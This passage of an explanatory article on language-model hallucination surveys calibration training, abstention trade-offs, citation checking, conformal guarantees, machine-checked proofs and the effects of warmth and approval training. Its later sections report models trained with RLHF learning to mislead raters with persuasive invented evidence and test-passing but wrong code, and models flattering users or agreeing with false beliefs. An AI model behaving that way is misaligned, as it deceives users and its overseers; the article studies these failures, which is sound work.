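They then tested the models on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Switching from the most optimistic instruction to the most cautious one reduced the larger model's wrong answers from 79.1% of the problems to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

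The optimistic model attempted every problem and solved about 21% of them, while the cautious one solved about 18% and declined about 73%. The share of answers that were right rose from about one in five to two in three. This is still below the 80% that a threshold of 0.8 implies, perhaps partly because the logarithmic objective allows some answers that are unlikely to be right.

GracefulRL also solved more problems at the same error rate than RLCR combined with a rule to abstain below some confidence level. When Arora and colleagues trained the larger model with RLCR, its accuracy on AIME peaked about 400 steps into training and then declined, while its Brier score generally kept improving. In theory, an ideal model trained with RLCR never has to trade accuracy for calibration, but a small model with limited training apparently sometimes does. Arora and colleagues ran the RLCR version themselves,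 with different models and data from Damani's, so its developers might have got better results.

Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. AbstentionBench is a collection of questions that nobody could answer reliably as posed. The researchers measured performance on it with an F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains when it should and rarely abstains when it shouldn't. The larger model scored 0.677 with the most cautious instruction, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a same-sized model without this training, scored 0.590. But recognising that a question has no good answer is a somewhat different skill from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge.

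Caution can improve performance when one mistake ends the task. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. Running out of turns without hitting a mine counted as a fallback. Without a reward for falling back, the model won 67.4% of its games and hit a mine in 17.0%, mostly late in the game, when a reckless move was its only remaining chance of a reward. With a fallback reward (c) of 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained with the same fallback reward but a standard algorithm never won or lost a game.

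All of these models are small, and Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or other long tasks. It is also unclear what a safe fallback would be in such tasks, since an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may do more harm than one that finishes it badly.

### Calibration is not discrimination

A model can only act on differences it can detect, however well a developer designs the reward. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* uses this limit to make a pessimistic argument about factual questions that a model answers from memory. The researchers argue that developers have reduced errors mainly by teaching models more facts, and much less by improving models' ability to distinguish what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that models may never be able to make this distinction perfectly.

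Their argument relies on a measure of discrimination called AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every confidence threshold, where an answer is accepted if its confidence is above the threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and chance gives 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues reported the same statistic as AUC.

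The researchers simulated 25,000 answers from a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Its confidence is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the model has to abstain so often that it discards 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it discards about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
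|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Abstaining, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| Abstaining, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| Abstaining, AUROC 0.95 | more than 71 | 5 | fewer than 24 |

Even after that sacrifice, about one in eight of the answers given by the model with an AUROC of 0.71 is wrong.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the unfamiliar tasks, up from 0.50 after ordinary RL. The model's confidence therefore became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but no better than in the simulation. RLCR also improved the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that put 62% on every answer would have scored 0.24. Most of the improvement could have come from learning how often the model was right overall.

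### A law or the state of the art?

The case for a lasting limit rests mostly on past results. In the work that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reviews, AUROC on realistic factual questions generally falls between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, and GPT-4's best result on medical questions was also 0.79. These studies mostly tried to extract confidence from models that had not been trained to provide it. The paper also cites mathematical proofs that no model can avoid every error, but these proofs don't establish how high AUROC can go.

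In one experiment, researchers trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules, but not hallucinations. One would expect this result if nothing inside the models distinguished hallucinations from facts. But some researchers believe that such a signal existed and the training failed to use it, which would produce the same result.

GracefulRL looks like a counterexample. On AIME, the cautious model made only 11% as many errors as the optimistic one and lost about 15% of the right answers, whereas the model in the simulation kept 20% of its errors and lost 52% of its right answers. If we treat the cautious and optimistic instructions as two thresholds for the same set of answers, the AIME result corresponds to an AUROC of at least about 0.87, which is above the usual range.

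But a model working through a math problem can get clues that it may be wrong, which it doesn't get from recalling a fact such as a birthday. It can run out of time, reach a contradiction or fail to find a method, and the trained models wrote about such difficulties just before they abstained. AIME also mixes problems that a small model can solve with many that are far beyond it, and telling those apart is easier than spotting a mistake in a problem of moderate difficulty. GracefulRL therefore shows that the usual range is not a general limit for language models, but it doesn't refute the conjecture about facts.

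Current results on factual recall offer a rough test of that. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Artificial Analysis test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Nobody has published how many it would get right if it had to answer every question, but the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis lists for any model is 79%. If Carbon could do no better than that, it gives up at most 21 of 79 right answers, or 27%, to get its errors down to about 5%. If it could only reach 65%, it gives up 11%.

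So in the worst case, Carbon faces roughly the same trade-off as the simulation at an AUROC of 0.85, and it may well do better. This is only an estimate, and a test with many topics makes discrimination easier because a model can abstain on whole subjects it knows little about. Still, it suggests that a 52% loss is not typical of today's best models.

The best scores have also changed quickly. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. Those figures are now 79% and 4%, although the company has since revised the questions.

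But different models hold the two records. In the test's first ranking, some developers likewise led by hallucinating less and others by knowing more (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The trade-off remains, but it seems to reflect the limits of current models rather than a permanent one, at least at the levels in the simulation. We don't yet know whether training can raise AUROC on obscure facts above 0.95, where caution has almost no downside.

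### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* proposes a way around the trade-off. If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a model can avoid hallucinating without abstaining, by giving its best guess and saying that it is a guess. The researchers call the goal "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the confidence a model expresses in words matches its internal confidence in that particular answer.

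To measure a model's internal confidence, researchers ask it the same question many times. If 4 of 10 further attempts contradict its answer, its internal confidence in that answer is 60%. A second language model then estimates how likely a reader would be to believe the claim from its wording. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two figures. After an adjustment for how often a model is confident, a score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

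*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found a weak connection between models' stated and internal confidence. The study asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight sets of classification questions. The average correlation between these ratings and the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer was 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Smaller models often gave nearly every answer an 8 or a 10, so their ratings did little to distinguish one answer from another.

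Fine-tuning models to follow instructions seemed to worsen calibration. The calibration error of the ratings was 0.287 for fine-tuned models and 0.191 for models with pretraining alone. As with RLCR, changing the prompt was no substitute for changing the training, since adding remarks such as praise or criticism raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities.

The proposal has an important advantage over trying to eliminate errors, because a faithful model only has to report something about itself, and developers can check the report without knowing the true answer. But this also makes faithfulness a weaker goal, since a model that gives the same wrong date every time is perfectly faithful if it sounds certain. The researchers call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge. RLCR, which scores confidence against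 the truth, would penalise the model for that certainty and could teach it to express less confidence on similar questions.

Redefining hallucination doesn't eliminate wrong answers, either. Users who must accept or reject each guess still face the trade-off in the simulation, but they can now set the threshold themselves. A model that abstains below 80% confidence applies the same standard to someone settling a bet and to a nurse checking a dose. If it instead gives an answer marked "60% sure", the person settling the bet can use it and the nurse can look up the dose. This works only if people interpret the wording as intended, and they often misread it.

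Teaching a model to hedge faithfully is harder than teaching it to hedge. Fine-tuning examples are fixed, but models differ in what they know, and a model's knowledge changes during training. If a developer trains a model to write "I'm not sure" about a fact it happens to know, the model learns to express doubt it doesn't have. RL partly avoids this problem because the reward depends on the model's current performance. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, and appear faithful until someone tests it on a rare name it knows well.

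This makes the presentation of uncertainty part of the model's design. A company can easily add a disclaimer to a finished chatbot, but it can't make the chatbot say "probably" only when an answer is uncertain unless the model has usable information about its own reliability and has been trained to express it.

A model's uncertainty also matters when no one is reading its output. A model with a search engine has to choose when to rely on its memory and what to believe when a web page contradicts it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites several studies in which AI agents searched for facts they could have recalled without searching. Failing to search when memory is wrong is more dangerous, because nothing prompts a model to search when it is confident in a wrong answer.

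## What can checks outside the model guarantee?

A model's stated confidence is still its own assessment of its answers, and its ability to detect its own errors is limited. Developers can instead decide whether to show an answer based on other checks, though those with the strongest guarantees apply to the fewest questions. These checks can use a cited page, a comparison of several answers, a set of questions with known answers, or a program that checks proofs.

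### Checking claims against sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This can make up for a lot of missing knowledge. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write short biographies of little-known people. Given the person's Wikipedia page, a model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. But the researchers supplied the right page, which a real system has to find, and a model can still misreport a page it is given.

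A citation checker tests whether the page an answer cites for a claim supports that claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI research tools, scores an answer by the share of its citations that pass. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations pass, for an accuracy of 57%. Claims without a citation don't count, so an answer with one good citation and twenty fabricated claims without citations would score 100%.

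*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on 14 models, using 130 research questions. A program split each model's report into sentences, matched them to their citations and downloaded the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the right topic and supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The table shows the share of citations that passed each test for five of the models.

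| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an average of 45% of citations failed the last test. Only about 11% of all citations led to off-topic pages, so readers who trust a citation because its link works and leads to a relevant page would miss roughly three quarters of the failures.

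More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of its citations supported its claims. That fell to 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% with two calls to 58% with 150. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up their sources when they have too many, though longer searches may also have led to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

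The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that may have been the model's own comments, and counted uncertain cases as failures. Other evaluations give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Current models may do better than those in the table, which date from 2025 and early 2026.

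A developer can run the same check before showing an answer, and delete or rewrite the claims that fail. But even a perfect citation checker would establish only that the cited page contains the claim. The page may be wrong, and a claim that fails the check may still be true. The checker is also usually another language model, which makes errors of its own. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained only to judge whether one text follows from another checked citations at least as well as much larger general-purpose models.

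### Asking the same question several times

A system can check an answer without a source by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. If the model invented its answer, it may well invent a different one next time, as happened when a model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

The answers have to be compared by meaning, because "Vienna" and "She was born in Vienna" agree even though the words differ. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called semantic entropy, in *Nature*, in 2024. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting hallucinations, describes the steps. The system samples several answers, and a second model judges whether each answer implies the other. Two answers go into the same group only if the implication holds in both directions. The system then calculates

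H = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the share of the answers in each group, or the total probability the model gives them. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they form groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. The system can withhold an answer or add a warning when H is too high.

Asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary (their entropy) catches arbitrary errors but not consistent ones. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a test in which LLaMA3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered reading-comprehension questions ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, it gave the same wrong answer every time. These answers have an entropy of 0, as do right answers the model gives every time, so no entropy threshold could catch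 them without also rejecting those right answers.

How well agreement between repeated samples separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the subject. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used this agreement to score answers from open models. The AUROC was about 0.82 on trivia questions, which is within the usual range for factual questions. It was only 0.60, not far above chance, on multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics. On a question with four options, a model can easily pick the same wrong one repeatedly.

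### A limit on the error rate

A developer can't tell from an entropy of 1.03 how often such answers are wrong. Conformal risk control turns a score like this into a statistical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), and Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues used it in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) to decide when a language model should abstain.

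The developer needs a confidence score for every answer, a target error rate and a set of held-out questions with known answers, which played no part in building the system. The method produces a threshold, and the model abstains whenever its score is below it. An error is a question that the model both answers and gets wrong, so abstaining never counts as an error. With n held-out questions and a target α, the developer chooses the lowest threshold at which

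(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 held-out questions and a target of 5%, errors + 1 can be at most 50, so the developer lowers the threshold as far as possible while keeping the model's wrong answers to 49 or fewer. The chance that the model will answer the next question wrongly is then at most 5%.

The extra 1 allows for the next question, which might be an error too. If all 1,000 questions come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. So under the lowest threshold that leaves at most 50 errors among all 1,000, the new question has at most a 5% chance of being an error. The developer can't calculate this threshold without knowing the answer to the new question, but the threshold from the formula is at least as strict, because the formula counts the new question as an error. A stricter threshold can't add errors, so the 5% limit still holds.

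The proof does not depend on how the model works or whether its confidence is calibrated. With a useless score, the guarantee would still hold, but the model would have to abstain far more often. The guarantee also holds when the model makes the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses, but meeting it can require abstaining on everything. This would happen with a 5% target if the model repeated the same wrong answer ten times out of ten on 6% of questions, because those errors would have the highest possible score.

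The limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. In the previous section, one simulated model answered 41 questions out of 100 and got 5 of them wrong. It would meet a 5% target, although about one in eight of its answers was wrong. Someone who receives an answer therefore can't learn from this guarantee how often such answers are wrong. The 5% is also an average over the possible sets of held-out questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

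Other versions of the method do limit errors among the answers given, with a high probability rather than on average. They need a larger margin for chance, and they can demand a great deal of abstention. Suppose a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong, and the developer wants a share of at most α among the answers it gives. Even if a perfect score let the model keep every right answer and discard only wrong ones, it could answer at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) of the questions. It must therefore abstain on at least

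(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. Kotte calculated this minimum for a 10% target, using the average error rates of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Wrong without abstaining | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into a fixed format | 3% | 0% |
| Multiple choice, humanities | 33% | 26% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 44% | 38% |
| Questions typed into a search engine (Natural Questions) | 80% | 78% |

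With realistic scores, the models would have to abstain much more. On Natural Questions, Kotte couldn't certify any of the models even at a 20% target. Kotte points out that the tasks that most need a guarantee are the hardest to certify. A better score can bring abstention closer to the minimum, but only a model that makes fewer mistakes can lower that minimum. This check therefore adds to the reliability that training provides but can't replace it.

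### When real questions differ from the test questions

The argument about shuffling fails if the new question comes from a different source. For example, if a developer sets the threshold on exam questions and then releases the model to patients who describe their symptoms vaguely, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

Experiments suggest this is a serious problem. Kotte set thresholds on one collection of questions and applied them to another of the same general type, such as a harder set of trivia questions. The error rate among the answers given exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, and in the other two the models met it by abstaining on nearly everything. A monitor that kept adjusting the threshold met the target in all 16 cases. However, it had to be given the right answer to every question, including those on which the model had abstained, and few chatbots could get that feedback.

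Even a change in the proportion of easy and hard questions can break a guarantee on error rates. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that after such a change, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty eliminated the violations for two of three models on a set of school science questions. But the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points, and on a harder test they abstained entirely or still exceeded the limit for some groups.

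Chen and colleagues studied a version for longer answers. It splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below the threshold, so that, with a chosen probability, everything left is true. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's claims, accuracy could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. It also fell when they added plausible falsehoods to the answers. Including similar falsehoods in the held-out data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty, which the method counts as successes because they contain no false claims.

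The known answers can be wrong too. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines this problem for models that turn questions into database queries. A lenient test may count a query as correct because it happens to return the expected result, even though it would fail on other data. A guarantee based on such a test limits only the errors the test can detect.

### Machine-checked proof

Checking a mathematical proof doesn't require held-out questions. People and AI systems can write formal mathematical statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the statement is true in every case it covers, barring a bug in the kernel. The author's reputation and writing style don't affect the result.

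The largest test of this so far came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. People announce proofs of it every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, which was about 17 million lines of Lean with no paper that a person could read. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the next day that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean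 Communities*).

A 940-page draft of another proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human in the ordinary way, appeared on the same day. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. The draft looked far more like a normal proof than 17 million lines of code did, so a reader judging by appearance would have chosen the wrong proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Torres lists four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Does the Lean version of the statement say the same thing as the original conjecture? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other one? And does it pass only because of a flaw in the kernel? The first check was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is tiny compared with the proof and many mathematicians could inspect it.

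Checking is harder when an AI system also writes the statement to be proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another leaves out the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes it false. The third amounts to the claim that for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. A proof of the third version would pass Lean's kernel but establish nothing about maximums. Existing systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three versions.

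*FaithformBench* (2026) identifies a more deceptive failure, silent correction, in which the translation turns a false claim into a true one. A user could then receive a valid proof and think it confirms the original claim. Such inputs occur even among statements taken from university textbooks. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 of these statements and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost necessary context.

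Some systems try to catch these mismatches automatically. *AIProver* (2026) instructs a model to match each clause of the original theorem to the part of the formal statement that expresses it, then look for anything the formal statement adds. This may well help, but it reintroduces the model's judgement at the one point the kernel can't check.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Most answers can't be put into Lean. A method that examined the model's internal activity could in principle work on any answer. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the numbers inside a model as it writes. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from internal activity, which takes less compute than sampling many answers. Such a probe would probably miss errors the model makes consistently, as semantic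 entropy does. The paper also covers research suggesting that internal activity can indicate whether an answer is correct even when the answer sounds overconfident.

Some researchers who study models' internal activity now focus on practical uses of this kind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how one team shifted to work it can test on safety problems in today's models.

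Probes offer no guarantee comparable to a proof or even a conformal threshold, because a probe can learn a pattern that accompanies errors in its training examples but not in new ones. A developer could use a probe's output as the confidence score in conformal risk control, but the guarantee would still depend on the held-out questions.

### Everyday questions without a checker

These checks suit some everyday tasks well. A system can compare a quotation with its source, run code against tests, or recalculate a sum. It can also check each sentence of a summary against the original document, but this won't reveal an important point that the summary left out.

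Personal medical advice is much harder to check, as with the chatbot that told a user with a headache and disturbed vision that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration. A citation checker could confirm that a medical website lists dehydration as a cause of headaches, but not that it caused this one. Ten sampled answers might all give dehydration as the cause and still be wrong. Setting a conformal threshold would require hundreds of similar conversations in which the diagnosis was later confirmed, and these would have to resemble the conversations users will have next year. A proof checker couldn't be used because the advice contains no formal statement to prove.

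For many questions people ask chatbots, an outside checker can verify individual facts in the reply but not whether the advice is good. Examples include whether to accept a job offer, how a friend will take a message, whether a contract is fair, and how a company's shares will perform. Some of these questions depend on facts that only the user knows, some have answers that nobody will know for months, and some depend on values, so there may be no single right answer to check against.

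## Does training a model's manner change how reliable it is?

When nobody can check a chatbot's advice, the user depends on how the developer trained the model. Part of that training is meant to make the chatbot friendly, patient and encouraging. It may also change the chatbot's factual answers, because fine-tuning for tone adjusts the same parameters that produce them. Developers often treat tone and accuracy as separate jobs, assuming that a model can learn a new tone without becoming less accurate.

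### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warmer changes its reliability. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, Mistral Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-8B and Llama-70B.

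The original and warm versions of each model answered the same 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical questions as a user might ask them, for example by asking about a brother's symptoms.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so this is a large relative increase, about 60%.

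The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version opened with "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and then said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

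Ibrahim and colleagues also repeated the questions with a remark from the user added. The remark expressed an emotion, concerned the user's relationship with the chatbot, or said how much was at stake. In other versions, the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models' in each case.

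| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Any remark about the relationship | 6.6 |
| A remark about the stakes | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap between the warm and original models when users stated a false belief. The warm models were already about 7 points worse when users stated no belief, so the false belief accounts for roughly 4 more. Warmth training strengthened an existing tendency, since the original models also made more mistakes when users stated a false belief.

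The article's abstract gives a much larger range for the extra errors, 10 to 30 percentage points, and Oxford's announcement repeats it. The article doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at this range, and its averages show a smaller typical effect. The increase was below 10 points on each of the four question sets, and about 12 points in the worst conditions in the table. The range probably describes particular combinations of model, question set and added remark. A better estimate is 7 points for an ordinary question and 11 or 12 for a user who is sad or mistaken.

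### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also fine-tuned three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. The warm models' extra errors therefore came from something about the warm replies rather than from fine-tuning in general.

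Answer length doesn't explain the result either. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. So a developer who changed a chatbot's tone and then reran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

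Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the human habit of softening hard truths and telling white lies to avoid conflict. Because people do this, warm language often comes with agreement in the text that models learn from, and training that makes the warm language more likely may also make the agreement more likely. A model also writes one token at a time, and a blunt correction may be less likely to follow a sympathetic opening.

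It is less clear which part of warmth made the models less reliable. The rewritten replies included validating language as well as empathy and informality, and telling people that their view makes sense is close to telling them they are right. The experiment can't show whether a model trained to be kind without validating everything would make the same mistakes. The researchers also left most refusals out of the error rates, including those in which a model said it didn't know, so the rates don't measure the models' willingness to abstain.

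Instructing the models to be warmer had smaller and less consistent effects than fine-tuning them to be warmer. It still reduced accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs.

All five models date from 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, as today's leading models are. A current model might be less affected, or its developer might have trained it to resist false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They didn't test either method, so their results are a warning about simple fine-tuning for tone, which they expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep using.

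### When approval is the reward

A model can learn to please through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as well as through fine-tuning on friendly examples. RLHF trains the model to raise a score that reflects people's judgements of its answers, usually as predicted by a second model. This works well if people approve of right answers and reject wrong ones. When they can't tell the difference, the model can also raise its score by making its wrong answers more convincing.

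Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

The model could raise its approval rate to 70% by getting 75% of its answers right. It could also reach 70% without any gain in accuracy if raters came to approve 60% of its wrong answers. The reward is the same either way, so training will favour whichever change is easier for the model to learn.

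Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this can happen without anyone intending it. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, once with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward based on users' general preferences between chatbots. They also trained another small model to write programs. People then judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

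Training raised approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how often people accepted a model's outputs on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
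| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The published figures also indicate that practically all the extra approval in programming went to wrong programs. Approval rose by 14.3 points and the raters' error rate by 14.4. Approving one more wrong output raises both rates, while approving one more right output raises approval and lowers errors. If accuracy stayed the same, approved wrong outputs therefore rose by half the sum of the two changes, or about 14 points. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, people's error rate on the reading questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

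Approval training removed some of the contradictions that help readers notice mistakes, without correcting the answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. The wrong programs became harder to read but often passed the few simple tests that the raters wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier program, which raters could easily see was wrong, passed 58.3%.

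When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem was the flawed reward rather than RL itself. They also probed the models' internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into another model, but on these models the method did little better than chance.

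People were easier to mislead in this experiment than they would be in some other settings. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which nobody could read carefully in three minutes, so people had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward stood in for human feedback by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests, and it agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other. The models were also small and are now old. But the problem remains for any task that people can't judge well in the time they have, and more capable models can take on more of these tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues cite later studies in which training on human preferences made models seem more helpful while reducing their factual accuracy.

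### Why people approve of flattery

People may also prefer a bad answer because it flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since on general requests for advice people endorsed 39% of actions and the models endorsed about 48 points more. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the verdict was that the poster had. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

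The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. After talking to the supportive chatbot, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

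In an earlier version of the article with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that in the live conversations, participants trusted the supportive chatbot's competence 8% more and its morality 9% more than the other chatbot's, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants described both chatbots as objective or fair about equally often, so they didn't seem to notice that one was flattering them.

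One of the experiments tested flattery separately from friendliness, with each reply written in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral one. The style had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were or on whether they wanted to make amends, but whether the reply took their side affected both. A developer therefore can't fix sycophancy by making a flattering model sound more formal.

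These results may overstate the appeal of flattery compared with balanced advice. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would prefer most other responses to that, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiments also measured participants' intentions, not whether they apologised.

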